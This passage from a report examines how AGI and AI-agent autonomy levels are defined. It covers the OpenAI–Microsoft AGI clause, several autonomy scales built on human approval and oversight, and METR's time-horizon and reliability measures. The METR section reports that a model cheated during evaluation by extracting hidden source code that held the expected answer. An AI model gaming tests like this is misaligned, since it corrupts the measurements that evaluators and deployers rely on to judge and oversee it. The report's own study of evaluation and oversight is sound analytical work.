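- OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first.
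- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service in supplying OpenAI's models to developers, would last until AGI.

The new agreement had already lowered the stakes of reaching AGI, because Microsoft would keep its rights to use the models and products through 2032 even if AGI came sooner.

The announcement doesn't define AGI or explain how the companies would choose the experts, who would still need a criterion to apply. For the invented system that outperforms people at 60% of work by hours and 37.5% by pay, OpenAI could have argued for the first figure and Microsoft for the second, with the revenue share depending on the answer. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* called the arrangement a recipe for "a nasty lawsuit". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman said on the day of the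 announcement that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and to define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

In February 2026 the companies said jointly that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. An amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April then replaced the main conditions with dates. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

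The companies cited greater predictability, not the vagueness of AGI, as the reason. Sources suggested that OpenAI mainly wanted to buy computing power from Microsoft's competitors. Still, a fixed date such as the end of 2030 doesn't require a panel of experts to verify.

### Criticism of the stages, and a defence

In 2024 Axios doubted that the stages made AGI any clearer. It argued that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI, so companies might just be replacing one vague term with another. The o1 case supports this, since Altman could declare the second stage reached without having to meet any particular test.

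Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, objected that AGI doesn't appear on the list. It might arrive at the fifth stage, the fourth, or a sixth that OpenAI hadn't mentioned. The Decoder equated the charter's definition with the fifth stage, but a system could meet one without meeting the other. A system that runs the T-shirt shop does the work of an organization without outperforming people at most work, and one that outperforms individual workers at most jobs might be bad at coordinating a thousand copies of itself.

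Goldman suspected that the ambiguity was deliberate, because declaring AGI would free OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft and the company could choose when to do so. The video's maker thought instead that the same clause gave an incentive to push the definition of AGI as far away as possible. Microsoft had that incentive more obviously than OpenAI did, so Goldman's reading of the contract is more natural. Neither critic had evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended.

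The order of the stages is also open to question, because a system might become a good agent before it becomes a Reasoner. Many people can run a household or a building site for weeks but couldn't solve doctoral-level problems.

OpenAI could answer much of this by citing the stages' stated purpose. In a post on X, it described them as a way to "help us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress". It planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and its board, and Bloomberg reported that it might change the levels. At the developer conference, Altman said the word AGI had become overloaded, and he qualified his list of the five names with "roughly". Five rough names work quite well for telling investors what kind of product comes next, and chatbots, reasoning models and agents did arrive in the order OpenAI listed. An error rate for each stage would have added little for that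 purpose, and any figure chosen in 2024 might have looked arbitrary two years later.

This is a good defence of the stages as a rough guide, but it is weaker once OpenAI's chief executive tells developers that the company has "clearly" reached one of them. A developer deciding whether to let o1 answer customers' questions would want to know how often its answers were wrong.

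## Autonomy levels for AI agents: who acts and who approves, and seldom how often the agent succeeds

OpenAI's third stage, Agents, includes both a program that asks before every purchase and one that spends a user's money for days unsupervised. Several scales published since early 2025 separate the two by level of autonomy, much as the SAE levels do for driving features. An agent's level usually depends on who plans, who acts and who approves, and rarely on how often the agent succeeds. In 2026 a few proposals began to tie levels to test results, and one of them sets a number for only one level, level zero.

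### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name each of the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* after the user's role. All three were at the University of Washington, and the Knight First Amendment Institute published the web version of their essay. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user, who may be a person or another AI agent.

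| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plans and directs the work | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work or takes over at any time | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work | Gives advice and preferences | Gemini Deep Research |
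| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a risky step | Approves, rejects or supplies a password | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5 | Observer | Does everything | Reads the log and can press an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research system |

To show that autonomy is a design decision, Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request. The user wants an explanation of the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At L2, the user and the agent divide up the plan, and the user keeps the data analysis. At L3, the agent drafts the plan and asks the user which literature to explore further. At L4, it chooses its own datasets and interrupts the user only for things like a login or the report's format. At L5, it delivers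 a finished report.

A very capable agent can therefore be at L1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions, and a weak one can be at L5 if its job is simple. Google DeepMind's autonomy table, by contrast, lists the AI performance likely to make each way of working with the AI succeed. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency but is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised.

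None of the five level descriptions, in the web version or the PDF, contains a success rate, an error rate or a condition on repeated attempts. Reliability appears instead as a reason for choosing a level. Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes work, and L2 when the agent can't reliably complete some kinds of task. They think L4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions, and they warn that at L5 simple errors can compound over many steps. A developer who ignored this advice would be making a poor choice, but the agent's level would stay the same because it depends on the agent's design.

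### Autonomy certificates and the threshold T

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and surroundings. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

The developer would submit a working agent together with an "autonomy case", a body of evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests to check whether the agent meets the objectives in the autonomy case. If it did, the developer would get the certificate. Otherwise, the developer could revise the agent or the autonomy case. Giving the agent a new tool, such as one that can alter a database, could invalidate the certificate and require a renewal.

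Auditors could use the certificates to focus on long-term planning in L4 and L5 agents, and on how well L2 and L3 agents ask for feedback. Developers could use them to avoid building a team of only L1 agents, which would all wait for instructions.

This procedure doesn't require an agent to perform its task correctly. An agent that asks permission before every refund and proposes the wrong amount every time could still earn an L4 certificate, because it never acts with more autonomy than L4 allows.

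An accuracy threshold comes in with the test that Feng and colleagues suggest for working out an agent's level. They call it an assisted evaluation, and it looks for the least user involvement with which the agent reaches a threshold, T:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone. If it achieves at least T on all the main tasks, it is at L5.
2. If it falls short, a user helps it in further rounds, first only by approving and rejecting, as at L4, then with advice, as at L3, and so on until it reaches T.
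3. The testers use a record of the user's involvement to assign the level.

T stands for an accuracy or a completion rate, but Feng and colleagues do not give it a value or say who sets it. The developer might set it, since the developer writes the autonomy case that the issuer checks, or the issuer might apply its own T in its private tests. A lower T gives a higher level, so a developer seeking permission to run its agent unattended would benefit from a low T, which is a good reason to let the issuer choose it.

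It is also unclear how T applies to repeated attempts. If T is 75% and applies to the success rate on each task, Agent B from the earlier example is at L5, because it solves each of its ten tasks 80% of the time. Agent A has the same average but never solves two of the tasks, so it is not at L5.

The test also fits awkwardly with the idea of autonomy as a design decision. An L5 agent has no means of taking advice or approval, so if it fails to reach T alone, the testers must add an approval step before the next round, and they would then be testing a different agent. The assisted evaluation measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate is supposed to limit how much freedom it takes, and the two can give different levels. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as a sketch, so a later version could separate the need for help from the limit on freedom.

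### Four other scales

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) assigns levels according to how much of a program's flow the AI model controls. Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models, wrote the paper. The lowest level is a "simple processor", whose output has no effect on what the program does next. A "router" chooses between paths. At the "tool call" level, the model chooses which tool to run and its inputs, and a "multi-step agent" decides whether to continue and what to do next. A "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code.

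The level descriptions don't include a success rate. The paper discusses accuracy and consistency elsewhere, as two of the values that agents put at risk. An inaccurate model may pick the wrong tool at the middle level, make cascading errors as a multi-step agent, and produce results "wholly unaligned with human goals" at the top. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build top-level agents, because the risks grow as people give up control. They don't require greater accuracy at that level.

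Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* grades autonomy separately from the generality levels discussed earlier, using six grades, A.0 to A.5, adapted from the SAE levels. At A.2, the system automates "a range of" tasks while a person stays ready to take over. At A.3, it can perform the majority of tasks but needs input on critical decisions. At A.5, it can perform all tasks without oversight. These grades roughly describe the share of tasks a system can perform, but they don't specify how often it must succeed at a task to count as able to perform it.

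Another of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, "efficacy", measures an agent's power to affect the world, not its success rate. A warehouse robot that drops every second box could score higher on it than a flawless chess program. The autonomy grades don't rank skill either. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it is at A.3 because people start and end its games and handle technical problems. A Waymo car is at A.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want oversight to increase with autonomy, from periodic review at A.1 to continuous monitoring at A.4.

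The Cloud Security Alliance's scale is so far a proposal by its chief executive. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), a blog post of 28 January, sets out six levels modelled on SAE's and presents them as "an invitation to a conversation". At Level 0 the AI only informs people, who carry out every action. At Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 a person approves a whole plan. A Level 3 agent acts alone inside set boundaries, for instance approving expenses up to $1,000 and passing larger ones to a person. At Level 4 people only watch for anomalies. Reavis considers Level 5, where the agent sets its own goals, unsuitable for companies today.

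The post contains no success rate. Higher levels require authorisation from someone more senior, from a business owner at Level 1 to an executive at Level 4, and reviews might go from yearly to weekly. Reavis also says an agent could drop automatically from Level 3 to Level 1 when monitoring detects anomalies. That would make the level depend on behaviour, but he doesn't suggest how many anomalies should trigger the drop. He also leaves open how anyone would verify that an agent is operating at its claimed level.

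*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026), a paper by ExxonMobil staff, uses two scales. One runs from C1 to C5 and describes what an agent can do, from recognising patterns to running an entire operation. The other runs from A1 to A5 and describes what the company permits, with nicknames for the person's role: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". An agent's permission level can't exceed its capability level, so a C3 agent may have at most A3. Reviewers then choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

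For example, one ExxonMobil system finds gaps in drilling data, diagnoses the cause and runs a repair job. It is at C4, but the company keeps it at A3, where a person approves consequential actions. This is because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is at C3 but may only give advice (A2), because engineers cannot correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Its results are also harder to check against actual data than the first system's.

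Reliability influenced the design of both systems. Their specialised agents use short chains of reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues explain that the data system does so because language models become less reliable over longer chains. However, the capability levels only require an agent to be "able to" do things. The company's risk questionnaire could include an error rate, but the framework doesn't require one.

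| Scheme | What sets the level | Reliability condition | Exact wording, with the level it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, level descriptions | The user's role | None | "Agent plans and executes all tasks" (L5) |
| Feng and colleagues, assisted evaluation | The help needed to reach T | A threshold with no value | "at least T on all main tasks" (L5) |
| Mitchell and colleagues | What the model controls in the program | None in the level descriptions | "Model controls iteration and program continuation" (multi-step agent) |
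| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Independence from a person's direction | None in the grades, only a task share | "can perform the majority of tasks independently" (A.3) |
| Reavis | What a person approves or monitors | None | "makes decisions and takes actions autonomously within defined boundaries" (Level 3) |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | What the company authorises after a risk review | None | "agents execute multi-step tasks under human supervision" (A3) |
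| Zheng and colleagues, capability | What the agent can do | None, and "able" has no rate | "Able to complete tasks defined by humans" (C3) |

### One refund agent in three schemes

Suppose a clothing shop has an agent that handles refund requests. It looks up the order, reads the shop's policy, and pays or refuses, repeating these steps until it can close the request. It uses tools written by the shop's programmers and writes no code itself. It never asks anyone for help, though staff can read its log and switch it off. It handles 70% of requests correctly.

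Mitchell and colleagues classify an agent whose model controls what happens next but can't create new code as a multi-step agent, one level below the top of their scale. If the user can only observe, Feng and colleagues place the same agent at L5, their top level.

Zheng and colleagues would probably rate the agent's capability C3, since it plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define. A strict reviewer might choose C2, because an agent that gets three requests in ten wrong isn't "able to complete" them. At C3 the shop could permit at most A3, though it currently runs the agent as if it had A4. A3 requires a person to approve actions unless they are reversible or the company has some way to limit the damage. Money paid to the wrong customer is hard to recover, so the shop would have to add an approval step, or perhaps a day's delay in which staff could cancel payments.

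Now suppose a better model raises the agent's success rate to 99%, with no other change:

| Scheme | 70% correct | 99% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent |
| Feng and colleagues, by design | L5 | L5 |
| Feng and colleagues, assisted evaluation with T = 90% | L4, with a careful approver | L5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C3, or C2 for a strict reviewer | C3 |
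| Zheng and colleagues, permission | At most A3 | At most A3 |

The shop now makes 1 mistake per 100 requests instead of 30 per 100, and only the assisted evaluation is certain to reflect the difference. Its result depends on the threshold T. If T were 60%, the original agent would already be at L5.

The result also depends on who helps the agent. In the second round, the shop adds an approval step, and a clerk catches four out of five wrong decisions. If the clerk never rejects a correct decision and the agent corrects every mistake the clerk catches, the success rate is 94%, which is enough for L4. If the clerk catches only half the mistakes, the success rate falls to 85% and the agent is rated L3 or lower. Two teams could therefore assign different levels to the same agent because one had a better clerk.

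### Permission or performance

Users need to know their role from the first day, which is one reason to assign SAE levels by design and also one reason not to add a performance condition to agent levels. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. A level that changed with the error rate could add to this confusion.

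Risk also depends on what the agent is doing. Reavis points out that Level 3 autonomy over easily reversible actions is very different from Level 3 autonomy over financial transactions, so one success rate for the whole level wouldn't suit both. Feng and colleagues note that even L5 may be justified in a closed simulation, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. A researcher may want to study an agent there even if it fails half the time.

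A performance condition might also encourage people to treat the levels as grades, as many already do with the SAE levels. Feng and colleagues, however, stress that more autonomy doesn't simply mean a better agent.

But each step up these scales usually removes a human check, as in the SAE example. The refund agent with the careful clerk made errors on 6% of requests. Without the clerk, it would need a success rate of 94% instead of 70% to match that error rate.

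The difference grows with longer jobs because errors compound, as they did for the agent that spent four days on a user's bookings. In an example from *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 independent steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. If a person checks the work after every five steps and corrects any errors, the job comes out right every time, with about one correction per job on average. Without those checks, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time to have a 90% chance of completing all 20 correctly.

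*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels in a method for sorting a company's agents by risk. An L5 agent always falls in the high-risk tier, which calls for measures such as outside validation. The method scores twelve dimensions of risk, including how far the agent's reach extends and whether people can undo its actions. None of the twelve is a success or error rate, so the refund agent would be high-risk whether it succeeded 70% or 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues want controls to become stricter as autonomy rises, which is easier to apply than requiring a higher success rate at each level but doesn't reward a developer whose agent makes fewer mistakes.

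The argument that required reliability rises with autonomy, which Rabanser and colleagues also support, gets the arithmetic right but assumes that the person at the lower level is really checking. If a clerk clicks "approve" on everything, an L4 agent needs to be just as reliable as an L5 agent. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of L4. The required success rate should therefore depend on how many mistakes the checks catch and how serious the remaining mistakes are. The autonomy level is a rough guide to how many are caught but tells the reader little about how serious the rest are.

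### The search for a number

A formal standard could settle the reliability figures. But according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, no published standard specified even how to state, in a form others could test, what a deployed agent may do and how autonomously. The lead author is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and several of the authors work with MLCommons, a group known for AI benchmarks.

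Their own proposal has five tiers, T0 to T4. As in the SAE levels, a tier depends on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it can't continue. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain. At T4, it works without approval and must be able to stop safely by itself.

Unlike SAE International, Hsu and colleagues let evidence from use change the level. If records show that staff approve everything by reflex, a T2 agent becomes T3, regardless of its software settings. They suggest measuring how long approvals take and how often staff edit or reject proposals, and inserting some wrong but harmless proposals to see how many staff catch. This is close to a reliability condition, but it applies to the staff, not the agent, and the tier definition sets no minimum catch rate.

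Hsu and colleagues separate an agent's reliability from its tier. Each deployment gets a "Profile", which records its tier, setting, permitted actions and controls, and pass-or-fail conditions called floors. An agent that fails a safety floor doesn't get a Profile, however good its average performance. The refund agent could be T4 by design and still fail a floor for that job. This meets the main objection to a performance condition, because a bank can set a demanding floor for wire transfers and a looser one for drafting emails without changing what T4 means. They also argue that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup has stopped paying attention.

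*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) does require reliability to rise with autonomy. Its four levels run from L0, where the agent only makes suggestions, to L3, where it acts alone and reports afterwards. An agent at a higher level must face more test scenarios and pass a larger share of them, but the framework leaves the figures for each level to the engineers.

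The numbers they give apply to the whole test. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios is approved, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's review before deployment, and one that passes less than 80% is rejected. If the scenarios resembled the shop's real requests, the refund agent would be rejected. To follow the rule about levels, a company would still have to replace the single 95% threshold with four of its own, each higher than the last.

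A high pass rate can hide the most serious failure. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent processed 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank is liable for such misses under Vietnamese law, so it might reasonably want a separate requirement for sanctions checks, where a 95% pass rate would be far too low.

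Only *Soei* (2026), an October proposal for recording the evidence behind coding agents' work, sets a numerical requirement for a particular level. Its levels run from L0, where the agent only proposes code, to L4, where it merges and deploys code unattended. An agent earns each level for one class of task at a time by meeting an "evidence gate". To reach L2, where it may hand back edits without approval for each step, an agent must verify or flag every claim about its work, keep one metric, UHR, at or below a target, and keep another, SLR, at exactly zero. The L2 gate doesn't specify the UHR target, and the L3 gate also refers to a target without specifying it.

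*Soei* also demotes an agent automatically if a new model pushes a metric past its threshold. Under SAE's rule, by contrast, poor performance doesn't automatically change a level. Automatic demotion suits software that may behave differently after every update. But a requirement of zero failures is hard to confirm by testing. An agent with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a failure, so a developer could pass the gate by luck.

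## How the assumed success rate changes the verdict

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on its tests, would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The highest estimate at an 80% success rate was about 70 minutes. If a level definition specifies a length of work but no success rate, companies could use the same test runs to advertise such a model as able to do either a day and a half of skilled work or about an hour.

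### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure at METR as a way of expressing AI abilities in human terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with updates up to May 2026, explains the procedure:

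1. Skilled people do the tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task in six independent runs, which makes about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for cheating and check that the agent had a large enough computing budget.
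3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project. A task has to be one coherent piece of work, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

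A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that the agent always solves half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance on each. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would therefore pass about a third of these tasks if it had to succeed in every run, and about two thirds if one success were enough.

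METR's reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon also explain much of the appeal of 50%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. It would also be much more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks. If a bug makes two tasks in every 100 unsolvable, no agent can reach 99% at any length, but the 50% horizon hardly moves. The logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so a small error in the measured success rate shifts the horizon least there.

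These are good reasons for a researcher tracking progress to use a 50% success rate, but they have nothing to do with how often an agent should succeed before someone relies on it. METR doesn't present 50% as a pass mark.

### The published figures and their margins

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 50% horizons of about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure in March 2026 after finding a mistake in its analysis. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Faisal's (2026) headline, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, includes no success rate. The article relays a report by The Information that, by November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

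METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR but doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the tests include few very long tasks and METR has often had to guess how long those take people. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about 2025, when METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that the leading models moved through.

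The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is much better established than any one model's horizon.

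A tester also has to decide how to count runs in which the model cheats. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR said the measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated such runs. Suppose 50 out of 100 runs succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. The success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the tester excludes those runs.

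The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate can change which model is ahead. tdko, a forum user, listed METR's figures when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% time horizon at 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes. But at 80%, o3 and Claude 4 Opus tied for the longest at 20 minutes.

### Converting one success rate into another

The logistic curve makes it possible to calculate the horizon at any success rate from two published points. Let t be the length of a task and h50 the 50% horizon. The chance of success is

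P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log2(h50/t))),

where b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are then e^(b × log2(h50/t)). At a success rate of 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so

b × log2(h50/h80) = ln 4,

which rearranges to

h80 = h50 × 2^(−ln 4 / b).

For any other success rate, the 4 is replaced by the odds at that rate, which are 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

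With 12 hours and 70 minutes as the pair for Opus 4.6, h50/h80 is about 10.3, its base-2 logarithm is about 3.36, and b is about 0.41. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. The table applies the same calculation to two older models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | b | Implied at 95% | Implied at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.63 | 3.6 minutes | 35 seconds |
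| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.56 | 3.7 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 0.41 | 5.1 minutes | 19 seconds |

Opus 4.6 is far ahead at 50% and last at 99%. This doesn't show that it is worse than o3 at half-minute tasks, because the last two columns are extrapolations that METR's data cannot confirm, and they depend heavily on b. A few odd failures on easy tasks are enough to flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and lowers the 99% horizon much more. METR also measured Opus 4.6 on a larger set of tasks than the older models, so even the slopes aren't strictly comparable.

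The shape of the curve is also an assumption. A Weibull curve, which engineers often use for failures over time, can pass through the same two points for Opus 4.6, but it gives about 7 seconds at 99% instead of 19. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. The formula puts Opus 4.6's success rate at 97% at the start of that range and 87% at the end. If the true rate is nearly flat there, it probably either stays above 95% for tasks of up to half an hour or is already below 95% at two minutes, which would make the implied figure of five minutes too short or too long, respectively.

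METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. But in the table, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew less than threefold. Because the task set changed and the confidence interval is so wide, this difference isn't enough to overturn METR's view, but it is a reason not to assume that reliability at short tasks improves as fast as success at long ones.

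### A level that asks for several days of work

OpenAI's third stage, Agents, describes systems that can spend several days acting for a user. Suppose a tester reads this as a task that would take a person three eight-hour days, or 24 hours. The table compares a model like Opus 4.6 with an invented newer one that has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a full working week, and the same slope:

| Required success rate | Longest task, 12-hour model | Longest task, 40-hour model | Which is an Agent? |
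|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 40 hours | The newer model |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours | Neither |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 17 minutes | Neither |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 64 seconds | Neither |

On a 24-hour task, the curves give the older model a 40% chance of success and the newer one 58%. Both models would qualify as Agents if the required success rate were 35%, and neither would if it were 60%.

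The number of days matters much less than the required success rate. The newer model's chance of success is 63% if "several" means two days and 50% if it means five. It therefore qualifies on either reading when the required rate is 50%, and on neither when the required rate is 80%.

The same gap also corresponds to a difference in calendar time. From 2019 to 2025 the leading 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, as METR (2026) confirmed when it released its larger set of tasks in January. *METR Time Horizons* puts more recent growth at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months, the pace Faisal reports for November. If the slope stays at 0.41, the gap between a 50% and an 80% requirement is about a year of progress at the recent pace and almost two years at the older one. People who agree on every measurement could therefore give dates a year apart for the arrival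 of the same level.

All this assumes that the several days of work are one coherent task. Much office work is a series of separate short jobs, and the model is less likely to get all of those right. On one-hour tasks, the curve for Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of about 81%. If three days of work consist of 24 unrelated one-hour tasks, the chance of completing all of them correctly is less than 1%, compared with 40% for a single 24-hour task. An employer might accept 19 or 20 correct results out of 24, but if every one has to be right, as with a run of payments, the model is far below the level.

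Reliability engineers would find such a level definition incomplete. Rabanser and colleagues explain that reliability in this field means the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. "Several days" specifies the period but not the probability or the conditions.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than only by automatic tests. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

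The newest data come from OpenAI, which reported in November 2026 how its agents performed on research tasks set by its own staff. The agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. An agent can thus pass at one kind of research work and fail badly at another, even if the tester requires the same success rate for both.

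Given a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI's September claim to have an automated research intern that can do some tasks of a few days holds only if a fairly low success rate is enough for those longer tasks. Such a rate may be acceptable for an intern whose supervisor reads everything, but it wouldn't be for a researcher who works alone.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the companies' data with METR's at an 80% success rate. From ECI, an index of general AI capability, he estimates that the best models of 1 September would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. He calculates that this is 133 times the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google, which puts the companies' horizons at roughly 12 and 9 minutes. With the models matched, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

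The 26.7-hour figure is inferred from another index and lies beyond the range where METR trusted its own tests. One objection Naam discusses, that some real tasks are impossible, also deserves more weight than it might seem to. Staff sometimes ask for things nobody could do, for instance because the data don't exist. If 15% of tasks were like this, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. For a model with the Opus 4.6 curve, the measured 80% horizon would fall from 70 minutes to about 7, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 12 hours to 6.6. If 20% of tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

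So a ratio of 33, or even 133 at an 80% success rate, doesn't show that the agents are that many times less able in real work. A moderate share of hopeless requests could produce a large part of it. Naam is still right that someone who expects a 26-hour horizon to hold in office work will be disappointed, since a manager has to redo failed work whether the agent or the request was at fault.

METR has begun to test less tidy work itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It adds that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had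 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The success rate on such tasks depends on the standard the judges set as well as on the agent's performance.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

A time horizon combines how hard a task the agent can do with how dependably it does it. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tried to measure dependability by itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* borrows four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divides them into twelve metrics:

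- Consistency is whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of computing.
- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user phrases the request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and is higher on the tasks it gets right.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes to an account, and how much harm results.

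The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide an agent's catastrophic behavior in 1% of cases if it behaves well in the rest.

The metric closest to this report's definition of consistency is outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs that succeed on task t. A task that the agent always solves, or always fails, contributes 1. A task that it solves half the time contributes 0. Agents A and B from the earlier example both average 80%, but A, whose results never vary, scores 1 and B scores 0.36.

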